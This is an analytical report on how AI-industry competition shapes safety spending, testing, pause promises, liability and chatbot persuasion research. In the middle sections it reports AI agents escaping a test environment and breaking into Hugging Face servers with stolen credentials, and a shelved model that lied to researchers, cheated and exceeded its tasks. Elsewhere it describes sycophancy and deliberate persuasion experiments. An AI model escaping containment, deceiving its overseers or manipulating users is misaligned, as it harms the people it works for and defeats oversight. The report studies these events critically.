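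This might explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they ask for rules that would bind their rivals too. Limiting what companies can spend may not solve the problem. When there are few companies, giving each more resources can make the outcome safer, because they put some of the extra into safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three companies to separate the danger caused by the race itself from the danger caused by ignoring harm to others. Under a rule that bound all three, the companies would accept another month of delay if it lowered a measure of accumulated danger by 0.0025. A company that ignored its rivals' losses would require a reduction of 0.0075, and adding a commercial prize that favours early arrival would raise this to 0.083. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026)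 addresses the separate problem of how one company should divide its chips among safety, capability and customers.

On those figures the prize matters far more than the ignored harm, but that result follows largely from Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half their computing into making AI more capable, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The split also depends on which problem is removed first. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the extra risk of catastrophe from racing, but removing it when companies already count all the harm from their own work eliminates only 39%. Each problem makes the other worse, so fixing either one helps a lot.

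In Gan's model, raising the share of computing that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but part of the benefit is lost because the companies respond by racing faster. These percentages are assumptions for a scenario, not forecasts.

### When rivals hold back

Competing AI companies don't always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader slows down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other.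 This is one reason to doubt the common description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects that description.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a while, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Companies that can react to each other over months can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is still holding back.

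The low-risk case is probably the relevant one for AI's effects on opinion and institutions. A false news alert or a slightly more partisan public would not bankrupt every AI company at once, so rivals share little risk that would make them more careful, even if the total harm to the public is large. However, a company also gains much less from releasing one phone feature early than from building the first AGI, so it has less reason to rush.

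Choi and colleagues model this everyday competition more closely. Two companies decide whether to launch a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. The earlier one wins more of the market, so both may launch too soon, particularly if their products are similar enough that both are likely to be safe. But if private tests reveal little and the two products share the same flaws, a company may wait too long, hoping to learn from what goes wrong with its rival's launch. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm. OpenAI could restore an older version of ChatGPT, but doing so couldn't undo any effect the newer version had already had on users' beliefs.

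All these models leave out much of how companies decide. Gan's companies gain nothing from serving customers, but real companies pay for much of their research with money from customers. The models also leave out boards, regulators, and staff with strong views about safety. They mostly treat the danger as known, although much safety research aims to find out what the danger is. In the spending example, a company that wrongly estimated the initial risk at 5% instead of 10% would spend about $180 million instead of $320 million. An honest mistake can therefore cause underspending without a race or a cost to outsiders.

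### Does safety sell?

A company has a commercial reason to provide safety if buyers will pay for it. For example, a business that uses a chatbot to answer customers does not want the chatbot to insult them or invent refund policies. In the spending example, suppose each dollar spent on safety brought back ninety cents in profit won from rivals. Safety would then cost the company only ten cents on the dollar, and it would spend the full $780 million without regulation.

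Buyers pay for safety that they notice and that protects them. They have much less reason to pay to protect a stranger whose picture someone else might alter. Flattery is even harder for the market to correct, because users are themselves at risk and may still prefer the worse product, as early users of the GPT-4o update did.

The race models also assume that safety slows a company down. But Ren and colleagues measured an overlap between safety and capability, so companies competing on capability may have made their chatbots more truthful without meaning to do safety research, while also making flattery worse. If companies do underspend, the gap should therefore be widest in work that neither improves the product nor impresses buyers. Research on how chatbots affect public opinion seems to fit that description. A company could thus have a large total safety budget and still spend very little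 on the work the public most needs from it.

### Making companies pay

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, their losses would match society's, and the shortfall in safety spending in the first model would disappear. Companies already bear some of these losses, because customers can leave after a scandal and because of liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that President Trump and others who expect AI to be safe point to the threat of liability. Mills also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over the next five years, which companies can recover only by competing hard. With that much money at stake, the threat of a lawsuit has to be large to influence what companies do.

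Liability works best when one person suffers a serious harm and can trace it to one product. A chatbot that made ten million people slightly more certain of their politics might do more damage in total, but it is hard to see who would sue, or for how much. A company also cannot pay more than it has. Damage beyond that limit costs its owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues for requiring developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophe. Insurers would have their own money at risk and could insist on minimum precautions.

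Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, is the best available test of whether liability makes companies spend more on safety. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In 2024 its two founders returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Weeks later a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to the company's chatbots. Other families later sued as well.

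The lawsuits probably led Character.AI to change its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats and introduce age checks (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). But this came about a year after the first lawsuit, and federal regulators were investigating chatbots' effects on children by then, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several of the cases, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the court filings. Other companies therefore didn't learn what such a harm costs or whether a jury would have held the two companies responsible.

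Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The accounts suggest that legal liability did not bankrupt the company by itself. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without lawsuits. These figures come from the chief executive and were reported by Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises them. Legal costs made things worse, but the filings reported so far do not show by how much.

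The case is better evidence of how little money a company may have left to pay victims. In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the chatbot platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bids total about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation of $1 billion. Even at that valuation, a company facing the risks in the spending example would have had too little to lose for any safety spending to pay off. Google was also a defendant, so the families could seek money from a much richer company, but most victims of a failed start-up will not have that option.

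Bankruptcy also created a conflict between the company's creditors and its users. The platform's records include intimate conversations, and state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. The company has since said it will not transfer minors' accounts and data to the buyer.

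Liability may have more effect on companies that can afford to pay large verdicts. OpenAI faces similar lawsuits over users' suicides, including one over the death of a 16-year-old, for which it denies responsibility. It is preparing to go public at a valuation in the trillions of dollars, so it could pay a far larger verdict than Character.AI could, and its owners have more reason to prevent one.

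## What release pressure does to safety teams, tests and promises

After training a model, an AI company has to test it, decide whether the results are good enough and write them up. If competition pushes companies to underspend on safety, the effects should show at these steps, in who does the testing, how long they get and whether anyone can act on a bad result. In 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of one model into about a week to meet a launch date. But in September 2026 it abandoned a model it had planned to launch the following month, because of what its tests found.

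Some of the danger comes before launch, since companies let their own staff use a new model first. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the public could not yet use the model that escaped.

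Outside testers may finish too late to catch problems before a company's staff start using a model widely. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, OpenAI said outsiders completed their tests of GPT-5.5 only after many of its teams were using the model. Meta said outsiders had finished testing its model before that point.

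### Cuts to ethics and safety teams

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. These disputes are weak evidence about release pressure because Google had no chatbot on sale at the time, though it already used language models in its search engine.

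Microsoft is a clearer case. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles, had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. Microsoft cut the team to about seven in 2022 and closed it in March 2023, while building OpenAI's models into its products. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which an executive told the team that the company's leaders wanted those models in customers' hands "at a very high speed".

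In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders of the team resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team that month. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. In October 2024, OpenAI also closed a team that studied whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

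A company can close a team and keep the work going. Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, over a third of them full-time, and OpenAI moved many of its researchers to other groups. But researchers who join a product group report to a manager whose job depends on the launch, unlike the manager of a separate team.

The most disputed departures of 2026 were those of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 9 OpenAI said that it had "parted ways" with them because an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three had already published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that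 talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, ABC News reported.

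These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A researcher could break a rule about sensitive information while telling an outside evaluator something it needed to know. OpenAI would then see a breach of trust, while the researcher would see punishment for safety work. Outsiders can't judge between these views without knowing what the three researchers shared. The direct loss is small for a company with perhaps 200 safety staff. The researchers were more worried that their colleagues would hesitate to disagree openly, and that OpenAI would go back on its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

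Heath reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August 2026 and paused some training of its most advanced models. It is hard to tell whether safety teams grew over the year as a whole. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, reporting ten or more at its safety centre.

### How long testers get

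OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o fourteen months later, after about a week of testing for the most serious dangers. Staff told the Washington Post that managers had fixed the date and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

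In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, another OpenAI model. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said in its defence that it had automated many of its tests. Automation does save time on tests that a computer can run alone, such as putting ten thousand questions to a model overnight, but it can't speed up a trial in which people spend weeks on a task with a model's help.

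Human uplift trials have become rare. These trials compare people who have an AI model's help with people who don't, to see whether the model makes it easier to do something dangerous, such as prepare a virus. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Anthropic had run one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. That may have been reasonable, because Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. But these trials are slow and expensive, so companies in a hurry would probably drop them first.

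In 2025, developers also published several safety reports late or not at all. A new model usually comes with a "system card" or "model card" that describes its tests and known faults. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier of AI. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card six weeks later. When a card is late, outsiders can't check the tests while customers are deciding whether to use the model, though the tests themselves may have been done on time.

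Testing time has recovered a little since. OpenAI and Google both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester to their latest model was between two and three weeks. That is longer than a few days, but METR had already had about three weeks with o3. OpenAI also gave some testers a version of GPT-5.5 without its usual refusals, along with the model's written reasoning, which makes each day of testing more useful. Staff shortages limit testing too, and were part of the reason METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly.

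The terms of outside testing still favour the companies. OpenAI lets testers publish what they find in the released model, but they need its approval to publish anything they learned before the launch. Google writes its own summary of outside testers' findings and has the final say on the wording. Google also told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, but the model's card did not mention these changes. None of the nine companies reported having independent experts check its own safety tests.

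The law has begun to change the incentive to publish late. California now requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they launch a new frontier model. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law sets no minimum time for testing.

### Who can stop a launch

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Its reviewers found nothing in Meta's rules that gives the board power over releases, and nobody at xAI with defined authority to decide. In most companies, the chief executive makes the final decision. No company publishes how often its leaders have overruled their safety staff, which would be more informative. In one known case,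 OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite expert testers' doubts.

The best recent counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model also tried to deceive the company's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

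OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be a major improvement, while competitors kept releasing their models. This is evidence that safety tests can change a launch. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Still, OpenAI gave up less by shelving the model than it might seem. It had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier the same month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, perhaps a month after customers would have received the shelved model. An agent that lies about its work and opens apps without permission is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. Shelving a model that customers loved but that harmed other people would test the company's resolve much more.

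Governments have also started to intervene. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Both interventions were for security reasons, so neither shows that officials would delay a model for misinforming people or treating them unfairly.

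### Promises to pause

A company can also try to bind itself in advance. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, to consider a pause depending on what its competitors were doing. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued.

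Kaplan is right that the public may end up less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals have not paused, because that is when the company is most tempted to continue. A promise that lapses in that situation will rarely stop it. Anthropic never announced a pause under the old rule, so the change may have had little immediate effect on its behaviour, but employees and outsiders now have a harder time holding the company to a standard.

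Other developers have made similar changes. OpenAI's framework now lets it relax its requirements in response to competitors. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment to pause and that Meta had also backslid. During the same period, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that they would support a pause if everyone joined. A joint pause could work better than a lone one, but the proposals so far don't define what would start it, what would end it or who would decide, and no company has offered to go first.

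OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026. It had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI also added monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Although changing the rules as a model nears their limit looks suspicious, few companies would accept that expense for show. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the following month.

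### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed public comparison of these practices. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, and no company scored above a C+.

| | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
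| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026, along with survey answers from the five companies that replied. They sent this evidence to seven experts, most of them professors, who each graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company got a C because the experts agreed it was mediocre or because they disagreed.

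The overall grade therefore depends on weighting all six areas equally. Existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could escape human control, lowers every leading company's overall grade. Anthropic's letter grades in the other five areas average 2.8, a B-. A reader who cares mainly about chatbots' effects on voters and courts could reasonably prefer that average.

The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If every indicator in their area counted equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade. The choice of experts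 probably matters more. One of them, David Krueger, founded an organisation that works on AI risk and called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous".

Companies that disclose little tend to get low grades, and the institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the letter grades. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B, but it would have struggled to rank Mistral above Anthropic on the same evidence.

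The tables in the full report are the best source for the grades, because the written findings can mislead. The Future of Life Institute's web page, two-page summary and full report all state that no company exceeds C- on existential safety. That is true, but it suggests that at least one company earned a C-, when the highest grade in the summary's table is D+. The full report's results text also gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while its tables give a C. The C fits the institute's scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3, because OpenAI scored 0.02 below that.

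The index's evidence also stops before the year's most important events at OpenAI, including the Hugging Face break-in, the August slowdown and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Counting what goes wrong

The AI Incident Database's yearly count of harmful incidents rose from 233 to 362, but this doesn't show that release pressure made AI products more dangerous, because growing use of AI could account for the whole increase. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, which is about 2.7 times as many, while incidents grew to 1.55 times their earlier number. If all AI use had grown as fast as ChatGPT's and reporting had stayed the same, incidents per use would have fallen by about 40%.

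That calculation is very rough, because the database also covers things like driverless cars and faked videos, whose use may have grown more slowly. Reporting probably changed too, since a few well-publicised lawsuits can prompt journalists to look for similar cases. The count also mixes faults that a longer test might have caught with deliberate misuse that no test would have prevented, so it can't show whether rushed releases did any harm.

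The test results that companies publish are better evidence of their priorities. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report their models' scores on capability tests, while few report results on responsible AI tests, which cover subjects such as fairness and factual accuracy. A company that reports no score may never have run the test, or may have disliked the result. Either way, customers can compare models on mathematics far more easily than on bias, which gives companies another reason to compete on mathematics.

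### Releasing in order to learn

AI companies have a serious argument for releasing early. OpenAI holds that no laboratory can predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so a company has to learn from real use. A series of small releases also gives the public time to adapt, whereas years of secrecy would end in a sudden jump. OpenAI did this in 2019, releasing GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watching for misuse between releases.

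An example with invented numbers shows how a staged launch can limit harm. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. Launching to 500 million people at once would harm about 5,000. Launching first to 500,000 would harm about five, with a more than 99% chance of at least one case. If the company hears about that case and fixes the fault before launching more widely, it prevents nearly all of the 5,000 cases.

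The GPT-4o update partly supports the argument for gradual release. Users noticed the flattery within days, after OpenAI's automatic tests had missed it, and the company withdrew the update. But OpenAI had sent it to everyone instead of a limited group, and some expert testers had already sensed a problem. Anthropic came closer to gradual release in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The Hugging Face break-in shows a limit of the argument, because a staged launch cannot reveal a danger that appears before the launch.

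Gradual release also works only for harm that somebody notices. A person whose political views shift slightly after months with a chatbot has no reason to complain, so a company could release a model in many stages and learn nothing about its effect on opinion unless it compares users who have the model with users who don't. It could do this by giving the new model to a random half of those 500,000 users and surveying both groups. Even if only one person in a hundred answered, the company could measure the average difference to within about 0.06 standard deviations, although the people who answered might not be typical.

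Developers also need time between releases to learn how each model affects its users. Gangwar reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all in September 2026. That left little time to study the first model's effects before the others arrived.

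## Whether companies test their products for influence on opinion

To find out whether a chatbot changes public opinion, a company would have to compare the views of randomly chosen users and non-users after some weeks of ordinary use. It would also need to know how many people talk to the chatbot about politics, because a weak effect on many people can matter more than a strong effect on a few.

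The effect could matter even if it is too small for most studies to detect. Suppose opinion on a ballot question is evenly split and follows a bell curve, and a chatbot that everybody uses shifts it by 0.02 standard deviations. Support would rise from 50% to 50.8%, enough to decide a close vote. An experiment needs about 19,000 people in each group to measure a shift to within 0.02 standard deviations. Few universities can pay for that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do it with a tiny fraction of its users.

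The tests that companies publish mostly measure how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade, or how balanced its answers appear, rather than how their products influence opinion.

### Published research on persuasion

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers matched.

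The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just their safety papers, and most of it has nothing to do with public opinion. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted 67 matching corporate papers out of 1,527. About 24 dealt with accuracy, eight with misinformation and six with "behavioural" risks. The search terms for behavioural risks included persuasion, flattery and addictive design, but also reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the intended task.

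Universities devoted 16 of their 3,578 papers, or about 0.4%, to behavioural risks. The companies devoted the same share, so the neglect of persuasion was not limited to them. Universities published three times as large a share on misinformation, while the companies published twice as large a share on accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect if companies prefer safety work that also improves the product. Overall, the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability (16%, against 12% at the universities).

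A keyword search misses papers that use other terms, such as "attitude change" or "political slant". More importantly, Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies often report their persuasion tests, and outsiders can't count unpublished studies. The 4% therefore measures what companies add to the public literature. Companies may know much more about their products' influence than they publish, particularly since they have users' conversations, which outside researchers lack.

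### Persuasion in safety frameworks

A safety framework commits a company to test for certain dangers before a release. The trial version of OpenAI's framework tracked four: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model above "low" only on persuasion.

The following year, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The version dated April 15 lists it neither among the three areas OpenAI tracks nor among the dangers it is still studying and may track later. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The reported changes to the framework in August 2026 were about hacking and monitoring.

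Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators. That approach has some merit, because safety frameworks are meant for severe harm, and a rule against political campaigning may prevent more harm than a laboratory test would. But investigators looking for misuse will find campaigns that break the rules and miss a chatbot whose ordinary answers nudge its users' opinions. Without a threshold for persuasion, no test result would oblige OpenAI to delay a launch.

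In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected strongly to the change and pointed out that similar frameworks at other laboratories had never covered persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to make commitments about it.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework. A representative told Axios that the company had built new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings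 and severe harm could reasonably result.

Google's threshold for manipulation is high. A model that shifted fifty million people very slightly would probably not reach it, because no one would have changed substantially. The threshold, which Google calls exploratory, also concerns misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses the model to manipulate people. In April 2026, the company introduced lower warning levels for weapons and for models that escape control, but not for manipulation. Google argues that harm from manipulation would build up slowly, leaving society time to defend itself. But slow harm is also harder to notice, so this is a better reason to forgo expensive security than to forgo testing.

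### What Google's tests measure

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of the model on 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that was told to win them over to a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google compared how far the two groups' opinions moved and how willing people were to sign a petition or give money to a related cause.

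Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the threshold. The comparison between models was not very sensitive. If the 421 people who talked to a chatbot were split evenly between the two, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.19 standard deviations either way, though adjusting for people's earlier answers could narrow it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a newer model under the same framework, so these are no longer the company's latest tests.

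*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study that used the same approach, with nine experiments on public policy, finance and health involving 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by subject and country. It did worst on health, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026).

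Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, and found that this did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. A company that wants to know whether its model changes opinions therefore has to test it with human participants, which is slower than having a computer count the techniques.

Google deserves credit for running these experiments and publishing the materials so that others can repeat them. But no participant simply asked a question and got the model's usual answer. Google came closest in an automated test of Gemini 3 Pro, where the model's only task was to help a simulated user reach a decision. Even there, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but because the user was simulated, the test could not measure any effect on people's opinions.

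### Tests of political balance

Companies have also begun to publish tests of whether their chatbots favor one political side. In November 2025 Anthropic described a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a language model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%) scored slightly higher, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

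OpenAI had published its own test for political bias a month earlier. It asked its models about 500 questions, some neutral and some loaded, and graded the replies for faults such as giving a personal political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed any sign of political bias. That could still mean up to 100,000 biased replies in every billion.

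These tests are inexpensive, and a company can repeat them for every release. They are not independent, because the company runs them itself and uses a language model to grade the answers, although Anthropic published its method and ranked two competitors above itself. The main limitation is that the tests assess the text of an answer rather than its effect on readers, who can change their minds after reading a perfectly balanced answer, perhaps for good reasons, and may be unaffected by a slanted one.

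### Telling chatbots to persuade

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared companies' models on real people. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and worked as follows:

1. Chance assigned each person to one of two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.
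2. Within each issue, chance decided whether the person talked to a chatbot or saw something irrelevant, such as a video that had nothing to do with politics. On immigration, a third group watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.
3. The chatbot was one of four companies' models. It had instructions either simply to persuade, or to persuade with facts and evidence.
4. Straight afterwards, everyone said how far they agreed with the policy.

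On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the campaign video. On the minimum wage, they raised opposition by about 14 points. A survey fault left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at about 6 points, using a figure from an earlier study adjusted for differences between the participants. The chatbots held people's attention for longer than the videos and typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, but many people would have closed the chat window if they had not been in a paid study.

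The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people, and each chatbot argued against the view the person already held. The table gives the average shift in percentage points.

| | Told simply to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

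Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive and Grok the least. The gap between them is fairly solid, at least on the minimum wage, where Claude's effect was 6 points larger than Grok's and the estimates were much more precise. The order at the top is less certain, because GPT-5 was more persuasive than Claude when the instruction was simply to persuade, and the overall figures have margins of error of roughly 6 to 10 points either way. A regulator ranking companies by persuasiveness could therefore get a different top company depending on the instructions used.

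The chatbots agreed to persuade in every conversation of the first experiment and in all but one of the second, where Claude discussed both sides instead. So the companies' rules about political campaigning did not make the models refuse this request. A company might still catch a real campaign by monitoring its customers' accounts, but the experiments did not test this.

### Comparing a chatbot with a deliberative poll

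Chen and colleagues measured how much a chatbot can change people's opinions, but some changes of opinion are welcome. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as a standard of good influence that people could accept whatever their politics. Organisers of such a poll ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then ask for their views again. If a chatbot moves people's views in the same direction as deliberation does, the researchers count this as a preliminary sign that its influence is healthy.

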